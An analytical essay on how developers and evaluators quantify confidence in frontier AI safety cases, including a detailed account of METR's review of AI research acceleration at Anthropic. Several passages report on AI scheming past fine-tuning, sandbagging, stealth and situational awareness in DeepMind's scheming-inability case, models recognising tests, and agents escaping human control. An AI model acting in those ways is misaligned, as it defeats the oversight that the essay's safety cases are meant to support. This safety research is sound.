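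Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe in detail in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Assessors first check the argument's logic, then search for defeaters, and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They calculate probabilities only for an argument that has passed the logical check, because multiplying probabilities produces a number even when the argument is flawed.

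Barrett and colleagues worked through the part of the case about new kinds of attack, using details invented for illustration. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the model goes offline within one more. These limits add up to exactly seven days, so the argument also needs a side-claim that no time passes between the steps.

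Assessors also have to judge how much the evidence adds to what they already believed. One measure is

weight of evidence = log(probability of the claim given the evidence / probability before the evidence)

If a test raises belief in a claim from 90 to 92 percent, the ratio of final to initial belief is 1.02, and the test contributed almost nothing to the high final figure. A rise from 50 to 92 percent gives a ratio of 1.84. Assurance 2.0 sets no minimum ratio, so each developer would have to choose one.

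The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that its writers, co-workers who did not work on it, and outsiders all look for defeaters. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues raise two: new attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and executives under pressure may not follow the shutdown plan. Until someone resolves a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it affects, and every claim above it, as unsupported.

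### Probabilities from a simulated panel

Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi procedure to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. In this form of expert elicitation, panel members answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate 40 kinds of specialist. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

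The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times for each of the template's eight defeaters:

| Defeater | Average probability that it holds | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% | 4 points |
| New attacks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay secret | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
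| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators choose tasks that favour release | 66% | 4 points |
| Testers cannot see how others have improved similar models | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

The small differences between runs show only that one language model answers one set of prompts consistently. Barrett and colleagues count this as a strength because another team could reproduce the figures, but in Lorenz and Fritz's experiments different models still disagreed after discussion.

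The researchers also tested the panel on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. This is weak support for the table, because a panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 40 of the 100 events had happened, a panel that answered 40 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated. The simulated panel did give less extreme answers than the humans.

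The ranking is also less informative than it looks, because averages over ten runs are precise enough to separate 73 percent from 62 percent, but not from 71 percent. The 19 percent for scheming comes from a language model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, before most of the evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

These figures describe an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to resolve most of the defeaters before finishing a real case. A finished case with the same figures would be too weak to rely on. The most likely defeater has a 73 percent chance of holding, so the chance that none of the eight holds is at most 27 percent. If the defeaters were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700.

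### Combining the probabilities

Suppose a safety case has ten subclaims, all of them necessary, and assessors are 95 percent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.95^10 = 0.60

If nobody knows how the subclaims depend on one another, the only guarantee comes from adding up the doubts:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

If an argument depends on ten subclaims, each held with 95 percent confidence, confidence in the whole argument can range from 50 to 95 percent. It is 50 percent if no two subclaims ever fail together, because their 5 percent chances of failure then add up, and 95 percent if they always fail together. Barrett and colleagues describe the sum-of-doubts bound as assuming independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that it also holds for correlated claims.

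The seven-day example has seven elements, counting the side-claims. Barrett and colleagues gave them invented probabilities between 60 and 90 percent:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

The doubts add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, each element would need about 99.3 percent confidence by either method. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 percent for a claim about what executives will do in a crisis, and this is only a small part of the full case. Even 95 percent confidence in the conclusion may be too low. If the remaining 5 percent were all probability of danger, the cost-ratio rule would allow release only if a wrong release were at most 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

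The figure is the probability that the argument holds, so a low figure does not mean that the model is probably dangerous. The model may be safe for some other reason. If it were still safe in 80 percent of the cases where the ten-part argument failed, the probability of safety would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 92 percent. But the developer would need evidence from outside the safety case to support the 80 percent.

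More evidence for one subclaim may do little to raise confidence in the whole case. If testers made one of the ten subclaims certain, overall confidence would rise only from 60 to 63 percent. More runs on the hacking puzzles, for example, would not show whether the puzzles resemble real attacks.

Some evidence supports several subclaims. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, fine-tuning helps show both that elicitation was adequate and that the model was not underperforming on purpose. Poor training examples would weaken the case for both subclaims, so an assessor could not treat them as independent.

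A second source of evidence for the same subclaim helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a developer detects 80 percent of new attacks by watching criminals' chat groups and 80 percent through reports shared by companies' security teams. Together the two sources detect 96 percent if their misses are independent, but only 80 percent if they miss the same attacks.

Bloomfield and Rushby built this distinction into their 2025 method. They no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding doubts for general use, because both calculations give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of how the argument is built. Under the new method, assessors first ask why a step has several subclaims. If the subclaims address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise from one level to the next. This does not apply when every subclaim is necessary.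 Here, the hacking puzzles must be realistic, the pass marks right and the elicitation adequate, so confidence in the step cannot be higher than confidence in its weakest part. Methods are still being developed. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) concerns their use on larger arguments, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) concerns how to build a figure up from an argument's parts.

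### The worst defensible prior

Any of these calculations needs a probability for each claim, and a critic can always object that the assessor chose a convenient prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. The calculation then uses the complete prior that gives the worst result while remaining consistent with that part. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for safety-critical software that must respond correctly each time it is called on, such as a nuclear plant's protection system.

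Their result for software with no observed failures gives a simple example. Suppose an assessor can defend a 50 percent probability that the software has no faults, but can say nothing about how often it would fail if it had some. The software then handles 100 demands correctly. If faulty software failed often, the test would probably have exposed it. If it almost never failed, it would probably handle the next 100 demands too. The worst prior lies between these extremes and puts the other 50 percent on a failure rate of about 0.9 percent per demand. Software with that rate would get through 100 demands 41 percent of the time and through 200 demands 17 percent of the time. The probability of another 100 correct responses is therefore at least

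(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41) = 0.83

No other way of distributing the undefended 50 percent gives a lower figure. For a future run as long as the past one, the guarantee is approximately 2√*p* / (1 + √*p*), where *p* is the defended probability of no faults. If *p* is 90 percent, the guarantee is 97 percent.

Without such prior information, a clean record is much weaker evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), after a failure-free test, the best estimate of the chance that the system will run equally long again without failing is only about 50 percent. By that reasoning, establishing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take more than 110,000 years of testing. Regulators can certify airliners because they have information besides the tests.

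For an AI model, the equivalent of a software failure is a successful attack. If a developer could justify a 50 percent probability, before testing, that the model cannot carry out an attack, and 100 test attempts then failed, it could claim at least an 83 percent chance that the next 100 would all fail too. But attackers may try far more often than testers. For the next 10,000 attempts, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent the developer started with. The developer would have to justify most of its confidence with something other than the test, which is hard for a system whose inner workings it only partly understands.

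The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and made under unchanged conditions. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the result. They also warn that a prior can be conservative for one claim and not for another, so an assessor cannot choose a single "worst" prior and use it throughout a safety case.

### Objections to a single figure

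*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, is the best-known criticism of confidence figures. It reviewed twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory (which separates disbelief from lack of evidence) or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Only two came with empirical tests, while most of the others came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer.

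Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten of the methods, then looked for similar arguments that would produce implausible results. They found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. For example, suppose a method takes the weighted average of ten equally weighted subclaims. If nine are certainly true and the tenth is certainly false, the average is 90 percent, even though an argument that needs all ten has failed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

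Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method is not susceptible to those counterexamples. That is an improvement, but Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. For frontier AI, a historical study would lack outcome data, as estimates of catastrophic harm do. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

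Leaving numbers out also has dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also note that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather.

### Ranked doubts and verbal grades

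Numbers may be more useful for comparing doubts than for settling the release decision. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on software for Assurance 2.0, recommends using them to keep track of an argument's strong and weak parts, but not to make overall decisions. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues assume that resolving the doubt about monitoring would raise confidence in one element from 60 to 85 percent, which would raise the total from 17 to 25 percent. Resolving the doubt about the shutdown plan would raise the total only to 20 percent. This suggests resolving the monitoring doubt first, and that order can be right even if the 17 percent estimate is badly wrong.

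The proposed formula for setting priorities is less convincing. It adds the probability that a defeater holds to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides by the effort required. With equal weights, the monitoring defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the shutdown defeater scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. But if refuting the monitoring defeater made no difference to the conclusion, it would still score 1.25 and come first. Multiplying the probability by the gain would avoid this.

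Another option is to put a number inside the claim. A developer might report 90 percent confidence that expected harm is below $100 million a year, instead of 60 percent confidence that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this where it is possible, and the top claim in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues takes this form, stating that expected harm stays below a set threshold. The developer then has a definite quantity to estimate and reduce, but still needs confidence in the argument. The case by Clymer and colleagues also depends on claims with no probability attached, such as that the people testing the safeguards are more competent on average than novice attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as after release.

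Assessors can also grade the evidence in words and give their reasons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The six reviewers used five grades, ranging from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate confirmation that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the evidence on situational awareness the same two grades.

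The reviewers decided against reporting numbers because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise total also would not have settled the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from new angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

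DeepMind's argument looks stronger than one in which every claim must hold, because the model only has to lack one of two abilities. If assessors were 80 percent confident that it lacked each, and the two were independent, they could be 96 percent confident that it lacked at least one. But the argument also assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers challenged that premise with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. If confidence in the premise were 70 percent, and independent of the rest, overall confidence would fall to 67 percent. The reviewers did not estimate overall confidence because they found too many unresolved defeaters.

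*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. The case includes DeepMind's inability argument as supporting evidence, and it was also not mature enough for an Assurance 2.0 confidence figure.

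## How do developers and regulators handle the uncertainty in practice?

Developers rarely calculate their confidence in a whole safety case. More often, they have added safeguards once they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft of the model's weights and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these measures, but it could not clearly rule that out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in August 2026.

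Both companies place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but "cannot rule out" has no fixed numerical meaning. Suppose a model fails 10 test attacks in a row and the danger level is a 20 percent success rate. The upper bound on the model's success rate is 26 percent at 95 percent confidence and 15 percent, or 1 − 0.2^(1/10), at 80 percent confidence. A developer could therefore rule out danger at 80 percent confidence but not at 95 percent.

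Caution also had fairly minor drawbacks in the two 2025 cases. Anthropic and OpenAI could still release their models, and if they had overestimated the danger, the main drawback would be filters that blocked some harmless requests. This approach works less well for AI that speeds up AI research, because much of the risk arises when a company's own staff use the model, before any release.

### Ratings in words

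Anthropic sets out its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back models until it had the required safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

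Some of the goals come with a stated level of confidence. In February 2026, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. It completed the goal on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That counts in the company's favour, but "moderate confidence" can't be scored like a probability because it might mean 50 percent or 80 percent.

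The risk reports also rate danger in words. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that, for February to July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests were saturated, meaning the models now passed nearly everything in them. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that it had overlooked for eleven months, and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A confidence interval for a test score would not reveal an oversight like the filter gap.

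A saturated test can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much. Anthropic has partly filled this gap by asking its staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see.

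Critics disagree about how to interpret such surveys. One critic, quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, pointed to an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. Taken at face value, those figures gave little reason to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Another view on the same page is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR trial is good evidence for this, since experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the direction of the error may have changed, but the trial is still a good reason not to base a threshold decision on self-reports.

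### The threshold for automated AI research

Zinner describes two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that AI's work on research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling.

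No single test can show that a model has crossed this threshold, unlike the thresholds for hacking and biology. Anthropic has to measure how fast a series of models is improving, and then work out why.

### METR's estimate

METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

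The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, and data on staffing and code. They also interviewed about 15 key staff members, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main public evidence that progress has sped up comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and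 most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration, so the choice of statistical model matters more than sampling error.

The choice of AI models also changes the result:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
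| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, index of benchmarks, November 2026 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement, November 2026 | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but an outsider would not have had those models' scores.

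Another source of error is the baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been a fifth higher, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2). The index also concentrates on tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI may be improving fastest. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that the index sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

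METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

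Anthropic's two comparisons can give different answers even if METR's central figures are right. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. Anthropic is then moving twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would without AI. With the same 80 percent share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI, which is still within the range that would not have surprised METR.

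Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and a high personal speed-up is compatible with a much lower one for the company. If AI makes 55 percent of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the whole process takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50).

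### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above 2 "plausible".

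METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR was right, because the 0.03 difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall conclusion that the public report "understates the level of acceleration".

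The disagreement was narrower than that verdict suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, concluded from the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

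Much of this disagreement is about the decision rule. In August, Anthropic in effect treated the threshold of 2 as unmet because its central estimate was 1.97. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, so a company that required proof of a doubling would carry on as before, while one that required proof of no doubling would treat the threshold as met.

### A threshold met by expectation

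Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it disclosed its change of position in filings for investors. Zinner compared three versions:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold.

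Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the determination concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

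A threshold based on expectation lets a developer respond earlier than one based on benchmark scores. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so by the time the trend has visibly steepened, staff have been using the faster methods for months. But outsiders can't check a decision based on expectation. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not include in its assessment because of Anthropic's redactions.

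Acting early is easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm. Reading METR's interval for the index as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40 percent chance that the pace has at least doubled. To minimize expected harm, Anthropic should then treat the threshold as met if missing a real doubling would be more than 1.5 times (0.6 / 0.4) as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop research at this threshold. Its plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and doing more security research and alignment testing. Most of that work would be useful even if the pace had risen only 1.5-fold, so the harm ratio seems likely to exceed 1.5 easily.

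The calculation would change if the threshold triggered a long pause, because a false alarm would then set research back by months and a ratio of 1.5 would be harder to exceed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back when it shows signs of trouble. The current threshold does not test that willingness, because it triggers no pause.

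### A break in the trend as the threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose defining the AI research threshold as a break in the trend of progress. This would make the threshold more objective, because anyone with the scores could test for a break, and the company could not declare or deny one based on private forecasts.

But analysts still have to decide where the break in the trend is. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. The highest estimate came from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, after which growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 index points a year. That estimate depends on very few models. The post estimates from a graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, about 161. A rise of 8 points in two months is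 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the 95 percent interval for the rise would run from 2.5 to 13.5 points, and the speed-up could be anything from none to fivefold.

Waiting for more models makes the estimate more precise but delays any warning that progress has sped up. Suppose the normal rate is 15.7 points a year, the pace doubles, and individual models typically land about 4 points above or below the trend. After three months, a new model would be only about 4 points above the old trend, which is within the usual scatter. The gap would reach about 8 points, or two standard deviations, after six months. In that time, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old rate.

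A trend can also break for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Someone applying a simple trend-break rule might have attributed the acceleration to automated research when the cause was a new training method. Anthropic's condition that AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling guards against this mistake, but it requires the judgement that a trend-break rule was supposed to remove.

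The proposal would probably work best as a backstop. A company could declare the threshold met early, based on its own forecasts, but would have to declare it met once a test fixed in advance detected a break in the scores. Those scores would need to include unreleased models, or the test would miss much of the evidence that METR found.

### The dispute over redaction

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

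Readers can see the index results and judge whether the pace has increased. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that they can see much less of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI causes 80 percent of the speed-up. The analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, is also redacted. Both the estimate and the analysis matter for the threshold because Anthropic's policy requires a substantial contribution from AI and a likelihood of further acceleration.

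Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

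The roadmap argument is a strong reason to withhold research methods but a weaker reason to withhold the forecasts behind the November determination, since Anthropic has already disclosed that it expects its pace to double. The company could publish its probability of a doubling by a certain date without explaining how the doubling would happen. Outsiders could not check the reasoning, but they could later check the forecast, and after several forecasts they could judge how far to trust the next one.

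METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was less heavily redacted, and it noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions. The study examined whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control, and its evidence may have been less useful to competitors.

METR's credibility depends partly on its independence. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A company could refuse access next time, which gives an evaluator some reason to soften its criticism. But METR criticised the August report openly and reached a conclusion that its own team had not expected, as thezvi notes. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evaluators provide somewhat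 better evidence when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they already believed.

thezvi would like Congress to see the unredacted report and supports a suggestion that it should subpoena Anthropic. That would let officials check the evidence without showing it to competitors. thezvi also credits the company for publishing things it did not have to, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including some alarming ones. A policy that punished such disclosures would give companies a reason to write less down.

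### Reporting standards and legal rules

A company that wants its results to be checkable can follow STREAM, an August 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. STREAM asks for the details readers need to interpret a score, such as how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how many times they ran each test, how uncertain the result is and how people performed on the same tasks. It also asks what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had answered that question for AI research, for example by stating whether 2.01 would have met the threshold that 1.97 did not.

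Company policies also leave most of these questions open. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI researchers, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Almost none had stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate. The scores cover only written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still test carefully. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

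The law requires developers to assess risk but lets them choose how to express their uncertainty. Under the European Commission's code, which requires the safety margin described earlier, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a verbal rating such as "moderate". A company can therefore follow the code without stating a confidence level.

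California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a confidence level.

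SB 53 also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is close to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that METR could also disclose which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. If the pace of AI research doubled, six months of progress at the old rate could occur between summaries.
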